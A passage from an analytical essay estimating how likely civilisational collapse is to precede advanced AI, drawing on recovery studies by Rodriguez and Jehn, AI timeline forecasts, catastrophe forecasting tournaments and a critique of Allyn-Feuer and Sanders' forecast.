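| Secrecy | Companies guard their processes closely | Companies keep their best methods secret, but others publish papers, code and whole models |
| Design by trial and error | Very common | Very common, with little theory to explain why some methods work |
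| Tacit knowledge or custom parts | A great deal of both | Some tacit knowledge, but the equipment is the same for many companies |
| Closed production line | Only after a collapse or a long war | Only after a collapse, a ban or the loss of most chips |

The biggest difference is how accurately people can copy the work. A computer program runs the same way for a stranger as for the person who wrote it, so α is close to zero for that part of the skill. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, including the failures and what the engineers tried. Beginners can practise on small models in hours, whereas a fab can take months to finish a single batch of chips.

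Rival companies have also worked out much of the skill on their own. If most observers are right that Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, the leading laboratories' unpublished knowledge cannot be very hard to replace. But some of it probably spread when researchers changed jobs, and knowledge would spread less easily that way if few researchers were left.

People can't practise training large models without many AI chips, so a long loss of chip-making would eventually end this skill too. But it would probably be much quicker to relearn than chip-making. Researchers developed most of the modern approach in about 15 years, starting with advances in image recognition around 2012, and for much of that time they did not know what would work. People with their papers and code could probably repeat it within a few years of having enough chips.

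## Would survivors of a collapse rebuild to the point of making advanced AI?

Survivors of a worldwide collapse would probably rebuild an industrial society, and their descendants would probably go on to make advanced AI. This could take from about a century to several thousand years. There is some evidence about the return of farming and industry, but the later stages are mostly conjecture, because people who write about recovery usually stop at industry and say little about chips.

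| Stage | When people first reached it | How a second attempt would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | After the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago | Much easier if crops and livestock survive |
| Industry | Britain, from about 1750 | Easier with books and scrap metal, harder with less coal and oil |
| Electronics | First transistor in 1947 | Survivors would know it was possible, but little research covers this stage |
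| Leading-edge chips | First chips made with EUV machines on sale in 2019 | Conjecture, apart from rough estimates of the population needed |
| Advanced AI | Not yet | Conjecture, and dependent on what survives of today's AI |

### How many people would survive?

Luisa Rodriguez, who has probably studied this question longer than anyone else, thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left, which would mean at least 99.999% of humanity had died. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how to feed themselves without modern industry. Other survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm.

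Small groups would also be scattered, so the same misfortune might not reach all of them. Suppose 8 million people survive in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group survives is still 55%, and Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for a group of that size. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence, since a nuclear winter would affect every group at once, though some much less than others.

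The surviving population could recover quickly. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), Rodriguez estimates that a population could grow tenfold in about a century at the pace of the 1960s, or in 240 years at a slower pace. The slower pace is about 1% a year, far above the average for most of farming history. At 0.1% a year, tenfold growth would take 2,300 years. Survivors would have plenty of empty land and would know about germs, so their numbers could probably grow much faster than those of early farmers did.

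### How long did Rodriguez expect recovery to take?

In a separate draft, Rodriguez estimated how long it would take to recover from a fall all the way to hunting and gathering. She chose this as a pessimistic case, and many collapses would leave people farming. Her calculation has five steps:

1. Farming returns within years if the climate is suitable, because people invented it independently in several places.
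2. The wait from farming to industry is random. If history took a typical course, the average wait is about 10,000 years, with a 90% chance that it falls between 500 and 30,000. If Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early, the average is about 90,000 years.
3. Survivors have advantages and disadvantages that early farmers did not. Each one multiplies the speed of recovery.
4. Dividing the average wait by the combined multiplier gives the recovery time.
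5. Humanity recovers unless a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, drives it to extinction first.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
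| All five multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these multipliers gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by them gives a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Her odds of recovery match a simple formula for a race between two random events. If r is the yearly chance of natural extinction and T is the average recovery time, the chance that recovery comes first is:

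1/(1 + rT)

Rodriguez takes r to be 1 in 870,000, an upper estimate based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. The chance of recovery is then 99.99% if T is 100 years and about 97% if T is 30,000. She also tries a rate of 1 in 14,000, which lowers the chance to between 32% and 99%. That rate is almost certainly too high, because a species with that extinction rate would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has.

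The weakest step in her estimate of the recovery time is the multiplier for institutions and values, which she calls "very speculative". Without it, survivors would recover at about half to nine times the speed of the first time, and the best guess would become 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her original range is also too narrow because she divides only the average wait by the overall multiplier. Dividing an unlucky wait of 30,000 years by her lowest overall multiplier would give a recovery time of 11,000 years.

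Another weakness of the odds is that the formula assumes survivors always recover if they have enough time. This is why even a recovery time of 18,000 years gives a 98% chance of success. If there were a 20% chance of some permanent obstacle, the odds could not exceed 80%, however low the natural extinction rate. The figure of 97% to 99.99% is therefore best read as the chance that natural disasters would leave survivors enough time to recover.

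Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and never finished it. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. In the 2021 interview, she expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most. By the time she published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

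Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Existential Crunch, 2024) reaches a longer estimate by adding up about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The 2,500-year figure comes from a study of 23 regions, in which the main growth in social complexity typically took about that long.

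Jehn's first stage is probably too long for most collapses. The early farmers of the Near East took 2,000 years partly because they had to domesticate wild plants, whereas survivors could start with domesticated crops such as wheat and potatoes. Many modern farms use hybrid seeds that do not breed well, but older varieties exist in seed banks and on small farms. At the other extreme, a reader of Rodriguez's draft estimated that survivors could get from hunting and gathering back to industry in 200 years, because they would have diagrams and broken machines to copy.

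Jehn thinks survivors would probably rebuild a pre-industrial society, but calls further recovery "quite uncertain". Industrialisation happened independently only once. Rodriguez points out that this is only weak evidence that industrialisation was unlikely, because Britain's methods spread before anyone else had time to invent their own. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

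### Could survivors industrialise without easy coal and oil?

Making steel, cement, glass and fertiliser takes a great deal of heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels. According to a summary by the video channel A Happier World, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that easily accessible coal is disappearing, and that without it a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise. He treats this as an extra reason to stop burning coal.

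A lack of coal would probably not be the main obstacle to rebuilding after a collapse in the near future. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation called *The Knowledge*, told 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal remains near the surface, for instance in China and Russia. According to Rodriguez, one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as the whole of Britain in 1850. Survivors would still need to live near such a mine or trade with people who did. Dartnell expects oil to be much harder to get, because companies have already taken most of what was easy to reach.

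Survivors without coal could burn charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make some of its steel. Forests would grow back on abandoned farmland within a decade or two. But as the population grew, people would need the land for food again. England was running short of wood near its towns in the 16th century, before it turned to coal.

Survivors would find it easier to generate electricity than to produce heat for industry. They could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels, or use mirrors to focus sunlight and boil water. Solar panels would come much later, since they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. One traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would light many homes, but it is not much more than the 40,000 that one European uses in a year, counting all forms of energy.

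The Long Now Foundation quotes Dartnell on whether a society could industrialise without any fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Industrialisation would probably be slower and start in a few places with good rivers and forests. Jehn's readers disagreed about this, and one argued that industry grew so fast only because coal was abundant, so a society without it might never repeat the process.

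Metal is more accessible now than it was in 1750. Dartnell notes that even after 1,000 years, the badly corroded steel from a collapsed skyscraper would be a rich ore. Survivors could also find tools that took a long time to develop. Craftsmen needed 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision screw, for example, but anyone who found a good one could use it to make more.

Books would help even more, and in dry places they could last for centuries. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including roughly 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of the most important books. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they thought enough university libraries would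 survive.

Dartnell warns that libraries are badly organised for rebuilding. A modern textbook may explain how a factory makes steel but not how to make it with a clay furnace and scrap. He wants guides that explain every intermediate step. Even without such a guide, survivors would avoid centuries of mistakes because they would know that germs cause disease and that a magnet turning inside a coil of wire produces electricity.

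Lasting warming seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it. A collapse in the next few years would stop most emissions while the world was only about 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and that warming would make some cold regions better for farming. The danger would be greater if the collapse came after another century of heavy emissions, or if the climate became too unstable for people to rely on harvests.

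### What if civilisation collapsed again and again?

Repeated collapse would matter most if each one made the next recovery harder. Suppose that the first rebuilt civilisation has a chance p of making advanced AI before it collapses, and that each further collapse multiplies this chance by d. The chance that every civilisation fails is:

(1 − p)(1 − pd)(1 − pd²)…

| Chance of success for the first rebuilt civilisation | No decline | Falls by 20% with each collapse | Falls by half with each collapse |
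|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 81% |

The last three columns show the chance that nobody ever makes advanced AI. The numbers are illustrative, but that chance depends heavily on how quickly the odds decline. If each collapse used up a large share of what the next civilisation needed, the first one or two attempts would matter most.

Each industrial civilisation would burn coal and wash phosphorus fertiliser into the sea, where it is hard to recover. Recycling also loses some metal every time. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure about rebuilding many times. But forests and soils would recover during a long gap between civilisations, and later societies might learn from the earlier failures. The cause of the collapse would matter too, because a pandemic would leave machines and buildings that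 a nuclear war might burn.

### How many people does chip-making need?

Estimates of the population needed for a modern economy range from under a million to about a billion, but none is specifically about chips. The best-known estimate, 100 million to a billion people, comes from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross and is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). His upper figure roughly matches the combined population of the rich industrial countries and China's factory zones.

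Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his reasoning for the lower figure. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a niche with 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, so an economy also needs universities and people to teach in them.

In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* (2025), the economist John Q points out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late 20th century. Its population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also suggests that about 600 million people might be enough, counting the United States and the foreign workers who supply it. A reader guessed that automation could lower the minimum to between 500,000 and a million.

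These are guesses about how many people could keep an existing economy going, and rebuilding one could take more. But a lack of trade might be a bigger obstacle than the number of survivors. If 90% of humanity died, about 800 million people would be left. If 99% died, the remaining 80 million could grow to 600 million in about two centuries at 1% a year. But 600 million people could not support a single advanced fab if they lived in isolated farming districts that didn't trade with each other.

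Survivors would also have to be rich enough to support a chip industry. In 2024 TSMC had revenue of about $90 billion, or roughly $11 for each person in the world, and spent about $36 billion on factories, equipment and research. At the same revenue per person, a billion people would bring in $11 billion. Much of TSMC's spending went on expansion, so a society of that size might manage with fewer factories and more expensive chips. But 100 million people would bring in only $1.1 billion, less than a fifth of what TSMC spent on research alone.

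Survivors would need the rest of the electronics industry as well as a fab. An expert interviewed for *Assessment of Vulnerability to Disruptions to the Supply of Semiconductors*, by Newkirk, Samaras and colleagues, estimated that an AI server with eight advanced graphics chips also needs about 30,000 simpler components. Survivors could probably make many of these decades before the advanced chips, and would need them for radios and machinery anyway.

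Advanced AI might not require the best chips. China's Huawei already sells AI chips made without EUV machines. But much older chips would be a serious handicap. Each graphics chip in the Titan supercomputer of 2012 could do about 4 trillion calculations a second, whereas a leading AI chip of 2025 can do over 2,000 trillion, though at lower precision. To match a training run on 100,000 of the newer chips, survivors would need over 50 million of the older ones and far more electricity. Better algorithms could reduce this number, but nobody knows by how much.

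The first time, it took about 70 years to get from the transistor to chips made with EUV machines. Survivors would know which methods worked, but they would have fewer engineers and customers, and they would have to relearn many skills that were never written down. It seems plausible that good AI chips would return 50 to 200 years after industry did, but there is no direct evidence to narrow that range.

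### Could surviving AI speed up the recovery?

Trained models would be easy to save at first. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) stored at 4 bits each takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. People have downloaded popular open models millions of times, so even a nuclear war would probably leave many copies.

The copies would not last long, so survivors would need to recopy the files every decade or so. Flash drives can lose their data after a year to a few decades without power. Hard drives often fail within 5 to 20 years, and magnetic tape usually lasts 15 to 30 years in a cool, dry room. Special film could last much longer. In 2020 GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on film in an Arctic mine, hoping it would last 1,000 years. That much film could hold about 40 models with a trillion parameters each, but a later society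 would have to build a machine to read it.

Chips could also last longer in storage than in use. Hobbyists still run home computers from the early 1980s, often after replacing a few worn-out parts. If survivors kept most of their AI chips switched off in a dry place and used a few at a time, they might have working hardware for several decades. Today's chips are more delicate than those of the 1980s, so this is far from certain.

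Running a model takes much less equipment than training one. The windmill with a generator would supply an average of 5.7 kilowatts, too little for a full eight-chip AI server but enough for about 100 laptops. Survivors could use a small model on a laptop to learn basic chemistry, translate manuals and help diagnose diseases. It could also explain how to make something with whatever tools they had, which would address Dartnell's complaint about libraries. Survivors would have to test its advice, because models make mistakes and contain little information about processes that companies keep secret.

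How much time this saved would depend on how long the hardware lasted. If AI multiplies the speed of recovery by m for H years, and recovery is not complete by then, the time saved is:

(m − 1) · H

If AI doubled the speed of recovery for 40 years, it would save 40 years. That would shorten a century-long recovery to 60 years, but a 3,000-year recovery only to 2,960. AI could therefore make a large difference where states and power stations survived, for example in Australia or New Zealand after a nuclear war, but only a small one where survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering. Survivors could extend the benefit by having AI write step-by-step guides and printing them while the machines still worked.

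The files could matter again at the end of the recovery. A society that had rebuilt good chips and could still read an old model could start with a 2026-level system and use it for research. This might shorten the last stage from decades to years, especially if the collapse had come shortly before advanced AI would have arrived.

### Would a rebuilt society handle AI more safely?

Hardly anyone has studied this question, and there are arguments on both sides. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on the video by A Happier World that neither extinction nor permanent collapse is likely. He is more concerned that the political and ethical systems that dominate a recovered world could be much worse than today's. A reader of Rodriguez's draft similarly feared that people with worse values might build those values into AI and make them permanent.

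Survivors might instead be more cautious, particularly if AI had caused the collapse. Rodriguez doubts this would last, because it would require every group to reject a technology that gave its rivals an advantage. A rebuilt society could also have less time to be careful than people have had since 1947. If it recovered a powerful model from an archive, it might be able to run the model long before anyone understood how it worked.

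## How likely is a collapse to come before advanced AI?

The chance that civilisation collapses before advanced AI arrives is probably well under 1% if advanced AI is two or three years away, and a few per cent if it is 30 years away. A war or disaster that only delays advanced AI is many times more likely than a collapse. Such estimates require combining forecasts of AI with forecasts of catastrophe, which people usually make separately.

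### What do AI forecasts leave out?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a higher bar than advanced AI, because it includes physical work. They were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures depend on that assumption, so they are not forecasts for the real world, where such a disruption could happen.

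Other respondents, whose instructions did not include the condition, estimated when machines would be able to do every job. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. They mention the missing condition as one possible reason, but it can't be the main one. For it to explain the whole gap, assuming constant yearly risks, respondents would have had to expect an almost 3% chance of permanent disruption each year, about the same as the yearly chance of the machines arriving.

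A forecast without such a condition may already allow for wars and disasters, and correcting it would count the same risk twice. If a forecast does assume that nothing goes wrong, the correction for a delay is simple. Let F(T) be the forecast chance of advanced AI by year T, q the chance of a major disruption before then, and D the number of years it would cost. The corrected chance is:

P(T) = (1 − q)·F(T) + q·F(T − D)

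A 40% chance of a disruption that delays advanced AI by three years lowers the survey's 50% chance of advanced AI by 2047 to about 48% and moves the median about a year later. The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. Respondents who gave a year for a set probability had a median forecast of 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a set year had a median of 34.

### Which would come first?

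A collapse would set AI back by generations or longer, so for a collapse it is more useful to ask which event would come first. Suppose that advanced AI has a constant hazard rate a, the chance per year that it arrives if it has not done so yet, and that collapse has a constant hazard rate c. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+c)t). The chance that collapse then happens in the next short interval dt is c·e^(−(a+c)t)·dt. Adding this up over all future times gives:

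chance that collapse comes first = c/(c + a)

AI forecasts usually give a median wait, M, instead of a yearly rate, a, but the rate can be calculated as a = ln 2/M, or about 0.69/M. With an illustrative collapse rate of 0.5% a year, if the median wait for advanced AI is 5 years, a is 13.9% a year and the chance that collapse comes first is about 3.5%. If the median wait is 30 years, a is 2.3% a year and the chance is about 18%.

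Real hazard rates are not constant. A constant rate implies a one-in-four chance that advanced AI takes more than twice the median wait, which some forecasters would think too high. Someone who was sure it would arrive in exactly 30 years should put the chance of an earlier collapse at 14% rather than 18%.

When the yearly risk of collapse is small, the chance that a collapse comes before advanced AI is roughly that risk multiplied by the average wait for advanced AI. A small chance of a very long wait can therefore raise the result a lot. For example, an 80% chance of a three-year wait and a 20% chance of a 50-year wait give an average wait of 12.4 years. With the same yearly risk, a collapse before advanced AI is then about four times as likely as it would be if the wait were certain to be three years.

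### When do people now expect advanced AI?

Several prominent people in the field expect advanced AI very soon. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 or 2029 (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). By AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg uses this term for a system that can do the intellectual tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than advanced AI.

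Early in 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Later that year, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thought AI systems would soon do AI research as well as the best people.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Erdil doubts that AI systems could make such rapid progress with a fixed amount of compute, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

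Larger panels expect a longer wait. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times their cost. If this happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the overall median is about 2057.

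Recent experience supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel made a similar mistake in its spring survey. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

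Eighteen months is a short time over which to test forecasts, and someone who correctly predicts the next software benchmark may still be wrong about AGI. Company leaders also benefit when investors believe AGI is close. A median forecast of three to ten years until AGI seems reasonable, with some chance that it takes much longer.

### How likely is a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity?

Few people have forecast collapse itself. The closest substitutes are forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, usually within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

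The best-known forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated the risks in teams. Its organisers have since repeated the question with a new panel of experts. They also put it to four leading AI models in September 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median answer. The last column of the table converts each forecast into an average yearly risk.

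| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.14% to 2050 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Not available | Not available | 20% | 0.29% to 2100 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Not available | 4.2% | 10% | 0.17% to 2050 |
| AI models, 2026 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% | 0.37% to 2050 |

The superforecasters' figures come from Hadshar, and the 2022 experts' figure comes from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. All the averages are below the 0.5% used in the earlier illustration.

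Much of the disagreement is about AI. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, the 2026 experts 2%, and the AI models 6%. Subtracting these leaves a risk of about 0.1% a year in all three forecasts, though the subtraction is rough because medians do not add up exactly. Nuclear war accounts for much of the rest. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, compared with 1.8% for a biological one and 0.05% for a natural disaster other than disease.

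An annual risk of 0.1% may be too low. It is at the bottom of the range of 0.1% to 0.5% a year that seemed reasonable for a full nuclear exchange. It also seems low given the odds of a war over Taiwan. If that war has a 5% chance of starting each year, a total risk of 0.1% means that at most one such war in 50 would lead to a catastrophe on this scale.

Nobody can check any of these forecasts yet. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to unusual ones. The AI models' forecasts were 0.04% for the next 12 months and 1.1% by 2030, which implies a sharp rise in risk, to roughly 0.3% in each of the later years. This may reflect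 a prediction that stronger AI will make the world more dangerous, or the answers may simply be inconsistent.

### What do current forecasts imply?

The next table uses two yearly rates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The lower rate, 0.1%, leaves out catastrophes caused by AI. The higher one, 0.4%, is slightly above the AI models' forecast for all causes.

| AI forecast | Median wait | Catastrophe first, at 0.1% a year | Catastrophe first, at 0.4% a year |
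|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, Minimal AGI | About 9 months | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hassabis | 2.5 years | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Erdil | 14 years | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 21 years | 2.9% | 11% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 31 years | 4.3% | 15% |

The chance of a collapse is lower than these figures. A collapse would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity, but industry and states would often survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth. Most European kingdoms survived even the Black Death. My guess is that between a tenth and a half of such catastrophes would lead to collapse. The chance that collapse comes before advanced AI would then be 0.04% to 0.7% on Hassabis's forecast and 0.4% to 8% on the expert panel's.

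People's disagreement about when AI will arrive therefore matters more than their disagreement about catastrophes. The yearly risks in the table differ by a factor of four, while the forecast waits for AI differ by a factor of about 40. On the shortest forecasts, even a very pessimistic view of war would make little difference. Someone who put the risk of collapse at 2% a year, far above any of these forecasts, would give it only about a 7% chance of coming before the date Hassabis forecasts for AGI.

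### Why did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrive at 0.4%?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a well-known forecast entered in a competition run by Open Philanthropy, includes wars and disasters in its calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. They list ten conditions that would all have to be met by 2043, and estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have been met.

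| Step | Chance | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Progress was promising, but nobody knew how to do it |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | Many skills need years of feedback from the real world |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | The brain may do far more computing than affordable chips can |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | Basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of work |
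| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | The investment needed might be enormous |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | Governments would react to lost jobs and security threats |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might warn people to slow down |
| War does not derail it | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, and AGI could provoke other wars |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | Engineered diseases would become easier to make |
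| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | One might occur every 200 years, with a 50% chance of a long enough delay |

The chance that no war, pandemic or depression derails transformative AGI is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. Including regulation and delays caused by AI lowers this to 38%. The chance of completing all five technical steps is only 1.1%, so the overall chance of transformative AGI is about 0.4%.

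The technical steps make the total so low. It would rise only to 0.7% if wars, pandemics and depressions were impossible, but to 38% if the technical steps were certain. "Derail" here includes events much milder than collapse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted any event that pushed transformative AGI past 2043, so a war that delayed it by a few years could count.

The technical steps look much easier in late 2026 than they did in 2023. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI companies train them on huge numbers of tasks in parallel. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, so slow feedback is still a worry for some physical and scientific work. The supply of chips has also grown quickly, with the world's stock of AI compute tripling in 2025.

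The 16% estimate for running costs has held up worst. It relied on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. At recent prices, $25 an hour rents about 14 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second, thousands of times fewer. Yet serving one user of today's leading models typically takes less hardware than that, so the brain was evidently a poor guide to how much computing such work needs. Robots have improved less, but advanced AI does not need them. Erdil does not expect AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at about human speed until 2027.

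Suppose someone now left out the robots and gave the other four technical steps 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%. Their combined probability would be 52%, which the original chances of derailment would reduce to 20%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why derailment matters more once the technology looks achievable. It lowers this forecast by 32 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original.

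However, the original estimates of derailment covered about 20 years. A 40% chance of war, pandemics or a depression intervening over that period is about 2.6% a year. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance would be about 7% over three years and 23% over ten. Hassabis could therefore accept these estimates and still be fairly confident of his forecast.

### What did the critics say?

Critics objected mainly to the method. If someone splits an event into enough necessary steps and gives each a moderate chance, their product will be tiny almost regardless of the subject. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying is valid if each estimate fully accounts for the success of the earlier steps, but people find this hard. Here, better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots might all come from the same underlying progress, so a world that achieved one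 would be much more likely to achieve the rest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected this objection. They acknowledged that any framework with ten steps is almost certain to produce a low number, but argued that their estimates allowed for the links between steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world did in 2023.

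The war estimate shows how hard it is to do this consistently. It rested largely on Taiwan, but the fifth step assumed that chip production had already grown enormously. A critic pointed out that many of the new factories would probably be elsewhere, so losing Taiwan would do less harm. The two forecasters called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where chips were made at the time. Their partial answer was that if demand for AI chips grew that much, Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's factories as well as TSMC's, leaving little spare capacity to replace what Taiwan lost.

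The same critic asked why the forecasters had included events that could derail AI but not events that could speed it up. An international race, an investment boom or breakthroughs by an early, expensive AGI might each put the world back on course. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, and with a 1% chance each, it would rise to about 3%. The forecasters agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

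Later events have mostly supported the critics. Investment has boomed, the United States and China are competing over AI, and AI systems are contributing to AI research. The forecast runs until 2043, but 0.4% already looks far too low. The list of derailments has held up better, because it named a risk that many other forecasters had left out.

### Does progress in AI change the risk of catastrophe?

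AI and collapse can each affect the other, but the formula c/(c + a) treats them as unrelated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk of war to rise as AGI approached. They imagined that if the United States invented it first, Russia might soon lose its export markets, military strength and standing in the world, so its leaders might attack before that happened. They also expected engineered pandemics to become more likely and natural ones less likely. Better AI could help someone design a disease, but it could also speed up vaccine development.

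Cyberattacks involve a similar balance. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in power grids, and defenders can use it to find and repair the same weaknesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts expected rapid AI progress to make cybercrime worse overall. They forecast that Americans would report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly and $46 billion if it progressed slowly, but even the larger loss would be far from a collapse.

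The same experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt governments to act before a deadlier event happened.

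Most of this extra risk falls after 2030, when advanced AI already exists in the rapid scenario, so it does not make collapse more likely to come first. Only the 1% risk by 2030 matters for the comparison, and some of that probably also falls after advanced AI arrives.

To include this effect, let c be the yearly risk that has nothing to do with AI, and let k be the extra risk that comes with the progress needed to reach advanced AI, however long that takes. The chance that collapse comes first is then:

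(c + k·a)/(c + k·a + a)

If AI arrives sooner, c applies for fewer years but k stays the same, so when the wait is very short, the chance is close to k rather than zero. The next table sets c at 0.1% a year, which makes it an upper estimate for collapse.

| Effect of AI progress on the risk | Median wait of 3 years | Median wait of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Adds 1% in total | 1.4% | 5.1% |
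| Halves the other risks | 0.2% | 2.1% |

An extra percentage point of risk more than triples the total if the wait for advanced AI is short, but raises it by only about a quarter if the wait is long. People who expect advanced AI soon should therefore worry less about the background risk of nuclear war and more about dangers that AI creates, such as a rival's panic or a disease designed with AI's help. The benefits of AI matter more if the wait is long, since building vaccine factories and repairing power grids take years.

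k is very uncertain. The AI models' forecasts suggest a weaker link than the experts' do. If AI turned out to be more capable in March 2027 than a model had forecast, that model's estimated probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. But the models' two scenarios differed only in AI progress over the next six months, a much smaller difference than the one between the experts' scenarios.

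### Why is a delay much more likely than a collapse?

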